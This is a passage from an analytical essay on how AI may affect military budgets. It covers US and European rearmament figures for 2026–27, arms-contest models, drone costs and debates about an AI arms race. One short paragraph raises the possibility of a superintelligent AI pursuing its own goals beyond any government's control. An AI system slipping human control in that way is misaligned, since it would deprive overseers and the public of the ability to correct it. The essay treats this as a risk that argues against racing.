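Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection explain this build-up much better than AI does. James Stavridis, a former NATO commander now at Carlyle, says governments in Europe and Japan are building for themselves what they can no longer count on others to provide. Poland, which borders Ukraine and has no leading AI developer, made one of the largest increases. It paid partly through a special fund that sells bonds, according to CSIS's *Defense Budgets in an Uncertain Security Environment*. Germany amended its constitution in 2025 to exempt most defence spending from its borrowing limit, and the European Commission loosened its own budget rules. Britain cut foreign aid to help pay for its target of 2.5% of GDP. These governments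 mostly borrowed or moved money from elsewhere, and they would have had less need to if they had a new surplus to spend.

In January 2026 President Donald Trump called for a 2027 American military budget of $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. *Why a $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Request Might Slow the Pentagon's Reform* (Vallone, 2026) quotes the reason as "these very troubled and dangerous times". The request combines a standard budget of $1.15 trillion with $350 billion of additional funding, according to Brookings' *The FY 2027 defense budget*. A separate request for $67 billion would help pay for the war with Iran.

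That war began in February, too late to explain the original figure, but it gave supporters a new argument. In the first five weeks the navy fired over 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles, while factories had been making about 90 a year, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The US military needs Trump's defense budget*. Much of the new money would replace weapons already used, which raises spending without making the country stronger than it was before the war.

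In dollars adjusted for inflation, the full request would be the largest American defence budget since the Second World War. It would be about 4.5% of GDP, roughly the same share as in 1979 and half the share in 1960. The increase of about $450 billion would exceed what Harris and colleagues allowed for a decade of AI arms race. It would also be five times what the military would gain if AI added 10% to output and defence kept the same share of GDP. If that output gain went only to capital owners, the spending increase would use more than nine-tenths of the new revenue.

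Congress may well refuse a defense budget above $1 trillion. After Democratic victories in the November midterm elections, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to colleagues that the country needed a strategy that required neither a budget that large nor "draconian cuts to critical domestic programs". The Council on Foreign Relations warns that rearmament without faster growth, higher taxes or cuts elsewhere could raise governments' borrowing costs and even cause a crisis.

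If a large AI surplus arrives, some of it will go to interest on money that governments borrowed for weapons they have already bought. It could also let governments carry out military plans they otherwise couldn't afford, because lenders worry less about debt when output is growing quickly. In that case, AI would help sustain an arms build-up that began for other reasons.

### The present build-up on the three measures

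The first row is adjusted for inflation, with 2026 output set to 100. The other two rows use current prices and cover a single year. The last row's figure holds only if Congress approves the whole request and the Pentagon spends it within the year, both of which are unlikely.

| Episode | Amount spent | Burden | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CBO projection, 2026–36 | 2.8 to 2.9 | 2.8% to 2.4% | About 0.4% |
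| European Union, 2025–26 | €418 billion to €454 billion | 2.2% to 2.4% | About 5%, if output grew by 4% |
| United States, request for 2027 | Just over $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion | About 3.3% to 4.5% | More than a third |

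## How AI changes what military power costs and what it is worth

How much a government spends on arms depends on what they cost and what they can win or protect. AI could change both. If it made weapons cheaper, a state could keep the same force for less money or buy a bigger one. If it also gave the strongest state an advantage that rivals could never reverse, being the strongest would be worth far more, and states would have reason to spend more whatever weapons cost.

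### When weapons become cheaper

Suppose an army spends $100 million on 10 drones at $10 million each, and AI then halves the price. If the army still buys 10, it spends $50 million. If it buys 15 because they are now cheaper, it spends $75 million, and if it buys 30, it spends $150 million. Its spending falls if it buys fewer than 20 and rises if it buys more.

How many it wants depends largely on its rival. In Fearon's model of accumulating weapons, two states stop building at the same number whatever the exact price, as long as weapons are cheap, so halving the price would halve their spending. Hoffman's tournament gives a different answer, because each rival's chance of winning depends on its share of the combined force. There the rivals spend equal amounts:

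spending by each = prize × c₁ × c₂ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)²

where c₁ and c₂ are what a unit of force costs the two rivals.

| Case | Prize | Cost per unit (A, B) | Force (A, B) | Each spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1, 1 | 25, 25 | 25 |
| AI halves the cost for both | 100 | 0.5, 0.5 | 50, 50 | 25 |
| AI halves the cost for A only | 100 | 0.5, 1 | 44, 22 | 22 |
| The prize doubles | 200 | 1, 1 | 50, 50 | 50 |

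In this model, if the price of weapons halves for both rivals, each doubles its force and spends the same amount as before. If the price halves for only one, its chance of winning rises to two-thirds, and both spend slightly less because they are less evenly matched. If the value of winning doubles, both spend twice as much. AI therefore raises military budgets in the model only by increasing the value of winning.

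AI may also change how many weapons a defender needs. In Fearon's model, a state builds 3 units when an attacker needs a 1.5-to-1 advantage. At $10 million each, those units cost $30 million. If AI halved the price but also cut the advantage an attacker needs to 1.1 to 1, the state would need 11 units, which would cost $55 million.

### What cheap drones have done to budgets

The best-known case of cheap weapons defeating expensive ones in the war in Ukraine was at sea. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small drone boats full of explosives. The boats sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions and largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet. On land, drones seem to have helped defenders, because neither army can gather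 troops for an assault without the other seeing them.

AI explains only part of this change, since people still steered most of these drones by remote control. Scharre expects the larger change to come when drones coordinate themselves. Armies need squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually, but software might direct 10,000 drones at once.

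The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists a US request for 727 Tomahawk cruise missiles at $3.87 billion, or about $5.3 million each. It also lists 353 of a new low-cost missile, the Multi-mission Affordable Capacity Effector, at $160 million, or about $450,000 each. One Tomahawk costs about as much as a dozen of the cheaper missiles, though the two weapons are not equivalent.

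So far, cheaper weapons have led the Pentagon to ask for more money. Its 2027 request included more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, three times the 2026 level, according to ExecutiveGov. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions. Another reason for the larger request is that the war in Ukraine showed drones were more useful than many officers had thought.

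A military could instead pay for drones by giving up older weapons. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, suggested doing this if Congress refused the extra money (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). He asked how many "exquisite weapons" the department would sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones.

Senators have shown little interest in that trade. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill, summarized in *Defense, 2027*, allots $6.2 billion to drones and counter-drone systems and $11.1 billion to buying, modifying and maintaining F-35 fighters. The committee moved money for 25 additional F-35s into the regular budget. The navy's version costs about $160 million per plane. The committee gave $1.9 billion of the $47.2 billion for munitions to new kinds, most of them cheap.

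Cheap weapons also impose costs on whoever has to stop them. MeriTalk puts the Pentagon's request for counter-drone systems at $20.6 billion, more than the $16.9 billion set aside for buying unmanned systems in its main drone programme. AI may be imposing similar costs on those who defend computer networks. Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* that attackers used AI in recent break-ins to American and Canadian systems.

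Low prices also attract new buyers. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and there were 260 in the first half of 2023 (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, 2026). The cartels' spending doesn't appear in any military budget, but governments have to pay for protection against the cartels.

This suggests that cheaper weapons will not shrink military budgets soon. But the evidence covers only a few years, and a new weapon usually adds to spending at first because armies keep their old weapons while they learn to use the new one.

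### Why armies may adopt AI slowly

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI to electricity, an earlier general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. They argue that such technologies change armies in many small ways and only after long delays. Armies had to wait for electrical engineers, standard parts and an industry that could supply them, so the countries with the strongest civilian industries benefited most. On this view, a state's lead in AI research may matter less to its army than how widely its companies and workers use AI.

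The Pentagon's drone programme fits their account. Less than a third of its $53.6 billion would buy unmanned systems, according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Another $13.5 billion would pay for a supply network to keep the drones working in a war zone, $4.5 billion for software that lets them work together, and $4.3 billion for operators, exercises and upkeep.

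Scharre also thinks adoption is the hard part. He estimates that the American military is five to ten years behind the leading AI companies. If those companies are six to twelve months ahead of their Chinese competitors, their lead gives the military little advantage, because it will not use today's models for years.

War can shorten these delays. Kempkey and colleagues argue that states learn from smaller wars which AI weapons work, and other states copy them. They count 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since the data begin in 1946. Electricity spread through armies that were mostly at peace for decades, so its pace may be a poor guide to how quickly armies will adopt AI in a period with this many wars.

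### Why the leader might gain a lasting advantage

The contestable share, the part of two rivals' surplus that force can win or lose, is small between rich countries today. Some writers expect AI to make it much larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the reasoning, though it argues against racing.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most mental work at least as well as capable people. AGI could do AI research, and each improvement could make it better at that research. A small lead might then quickly grow into a very large one, ending in superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human. The state that controlled it might find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no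 longer deter an attack, and the leading state could dictate terms.

Even a modest belief in this argument could justify a lot of military spending. In Adams's model, two rich and equal rivals each spend half the contestable share on arms, or 2.5% of income if the share is 5%. Suppose both governments come to believe there is a 10% chance that everything is contestable, and a 90% chance that nothing has changed. The expected share is then

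0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%

and each spends 7.25% of its income. Their military burdens nearly triple because of a possibility that both consider unlikely. This assumes that they weigh gains and losses in proportion to their size. A government that feared defeat more than it valued victory might spend even more.

The value of a lead also depends on how long it lasts. If being ahead is worth $100 billion a year and a government discounts the future at 5% a year, a permanent lead is worth $2 trillion today. If the rival catches up after two years, the lead is worth about $186 billion.

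### The case against it

James Fearon, whose models appear above, makes the main objection in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that AGI will not let one great power disarm another. An attacker would have to destroy nearly every nuclear weapon at once, with a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

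Rendall and colleagues also report the objection that spies could steal the leader's methods and make any advantage brief. They add that the winner might not benefit, because if a superintelligent AI pursued its own goals, no government would control the outcome, including the one that built it. This should make racing less attractive, but they quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed worse.

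In reply to Fearon, Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think such a victory is likely. Fearon's argument is more specific and, on invasion, more convincing. It matters less if the leader gains its advantage in other ways, such as by controlling the computer systems on which its rival's economy depends.

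But budgets depend on what leaders believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. One of Mueller's remedies, hardening and hiding AI facilities so that attacking them looks hopeless, would itself cost money. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and that faster and more open progress might shorten it. Miles Brundage answers that speed is the problem because it makes companies and governments neglect safety. If Kreps is right, military spending driven by uncertainty might fall once AI's abilities became clear.

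### Factories that could turn output into weapons

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have described an "industrial explosion" in which robots would build factories that make more robots, so industry could grow without waiting for more workers. The state whose industry grew fastest could switch civilian production to weapons before its rivals could respond.

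Suppose two countries each have 100 factories. One doubles its factories every year and the other every two years, so after four years they have 1,600 and 400. If the faster country then switches a quarter of its factories to weapons, it has 400 arms factories, as many as its rival has factories in total.

A country that could use AI to build weapons quickly would have less reason to spend on them early, because it could wait and build better ones later. Its rival would have more reason to worry, since a small military budget today would no longer mean a small army in two years. Limits on weapons would also be harder to agree on, because a rival would have far less time to respond to cheating than it did when the limits covered battleships, which took years to build.

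Factories are still far from that pace. The Senate committee complains of "persistent constraints of our defense industrial capacity" in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The Pentagon's supplementary request includes $113 billion for the defence industrial base, more than it includes for AI and autonomy combined. Nearly $49 billion of that would go to critical minerals, which robots would need as much as missiles do.

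### What governments and companies are spending

The Pentagon asked for $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy in 2027, about 7% of its total request and 0.3% of American GDP. The drone programme alone would cost more than the military budget of South Korea or Israel, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026). The table compares these sums with the regular bill in the Senate and the investment plans of four technology companies.

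| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pentagon request for AI and autonomy, 2027 | $102.5 billion |
| – drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion |
| – computing for AI | $46.0 billion |
| – other AI projects | $2.9 billion |
| Whole Pentagon request, 2027 | $1,450 billion |
| Senate committee's bill: drones and counter-drone systems | $6.2 billion |
| Senate committee's bill: total | About $1,073 billion |
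| Planned investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | Up to $740 billion |

The Congressional Research Service puts the computing project at only $29.5 billion, perhaps because its tables leave out operating costs. The Pentagon also describes the drone programme as a multi-year investment, so the request overstates what the Pentagon would spend in 2027.

Congress is unlikely to approve most of this money. The $102.5 billion is in the additional $350 billion, which Congress would have to pass through reconciliation, a special budget procedure. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a bill of that size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The regular request included only $1 billion for the group that runs the drone programme. The Senate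 committee would add $3 billion to that, but the committee's total for drones and counter-drone systems is about 0.6% of the bill.

China publishes no figure for its spending on military AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from purchasing records that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it, less than 1% of SIPRI's estimate of total Chinese military spending at the time. The records cover only part of what the military buys, and Chinese companies have made great progress since then, so it is unclear whether China has matched the recent American budget requests.

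Private companies are spending far more on AI than the Pentagon is. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to about $740 billion is roughly seven times the Pentagon's request for AI and autonomy, and 16 times its request for computing. Tom's Hardware put the four companies' combined investment in 2025 at about $410 billion. The increase of up to $330 billion is nearly as large as the supplementary request that Congress is resisting. Some of the money pays for warehouses, offices and data centres abroad, but most of it goes to AI computing.

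### Do data centres count as arms?

The chips in a civilian data centre can be used to detect bank fraud and, later the same day, to plan an air strike. If all $740 billion counted as military spending, the American military burden would rise from roughly 3.3% to 5.6% of GDP.

It would be a mistake to count most of this investment as defence spending. The companies are competing with one another for customers, and they would probably build much of the same capacity even if China had no army. National accounts record the money as business investment, as they do spending on steel mills. Peacetime investment in steel isn't counted as defence spending either, even though steel mills helped decide the world wars.

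The Pentagon's request for government-owned AI infrastructure is evidence that civilian computing does not automatically become military power. The new infrastructure would replace "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of chips, with regional centres near military commands and portable ones for the battlefield. The military would have little reason to buy its own data centres if commercial ones could already do all this.

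A rival may still see them as a threat. In their chapter of the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are closely integrated and often work identically. To check how a country uses its chips, an inspector would need access to its military and business secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that ordinary arms control will not work for AI, and propose that leading states and companies form a cartel. Its members would give military systems features that outsiders could recognise, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

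It makes sense to count computing as military spending only if armed forces buy it or a government orders it for military purposes. Other computing belongs to the surplus, because a state could use it for war but has not yet done so. This rule understates how much AI adds to military strength. Once a company has paid to develop a model, an army can use it for little more than the cost of running it, and so becomes stronger without much change in its budget.

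### Is there an AI arms race?

Rendall and colleagues illustrate the American belief in a race with a sentence President Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Scharre rejects the term "race" because scholars use it for rivals driving each other to unusually high military spending. A few years ago, Bloomberg found that AI made up about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre argues that, judging by the budget, the Pentagon's first priority is the F-35, even if leaders say it is AI. Scharre instead calls the rivalry an adoption competition, in which each military tries to be the first to learn to use AI well.

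Scharre spoke before the 2027 request, which would have given AI and autonomy 7% of the money and so weakened the argument. The Senate committee's bill supports the argument again, because it gives nearly twice as much to the F-35 as to drones and counter-drone systems.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, objects to the "arms race" label on other grounds. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology that many countries can benefit from at once. Leading AI companies are fighting for market share, which one can gain only if another loses, and people wrongly assume that the same is true of their countries. The label does particular harm to countries other than the United States and China, because it makes AI policy look like a choice between two sides. These countries would do better to find out where they depend on foreign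 chips, data and models, and to use public purchasing and competition law to reduce that dependence.

This is good economic advice for Vietnam or Britain, but it does not tell us whether two armies are in an arms race. Railways, like AI, were a general-purpose technology, and Britain and Russia still worried about each other's railway lines in Asia.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Neither has imposed the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes, China does not appear to be trying to build it first, and the American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the idea of a race mainly to Americans, many of them in the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe that a race is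 under way.

The US government has requested a large increase in military AI spending, which Congress will probably cut, and China's spending is unknown. This is too little evidence to establish that the two countries are in a spending race. But a contest to adopt AI could become a spending race if either side became convinced that the first to succeed would stay ahead permanently.

### AI spending on the three measures

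The shares of the gain are calculated assuming that American output grows by about $1.3 trillion a year in current prices. The company figures, included for comparison, cover civilian investment, some of it abroad.

| Episode | Amount spent | Share of GDP | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request for drones and counter-drone systems, 2026–27 | About $25 billion to $74 billion | Under 0.1% to 0.2% | About 4%, if Congress approved it all |
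| Four technology companies, 2025–26 | $410 billion to $740 billion | 1.3% to 2.3% | Equal to about a quarter |
| Chinese military AI | Unknown since 2021 | Unknown | Unknown |
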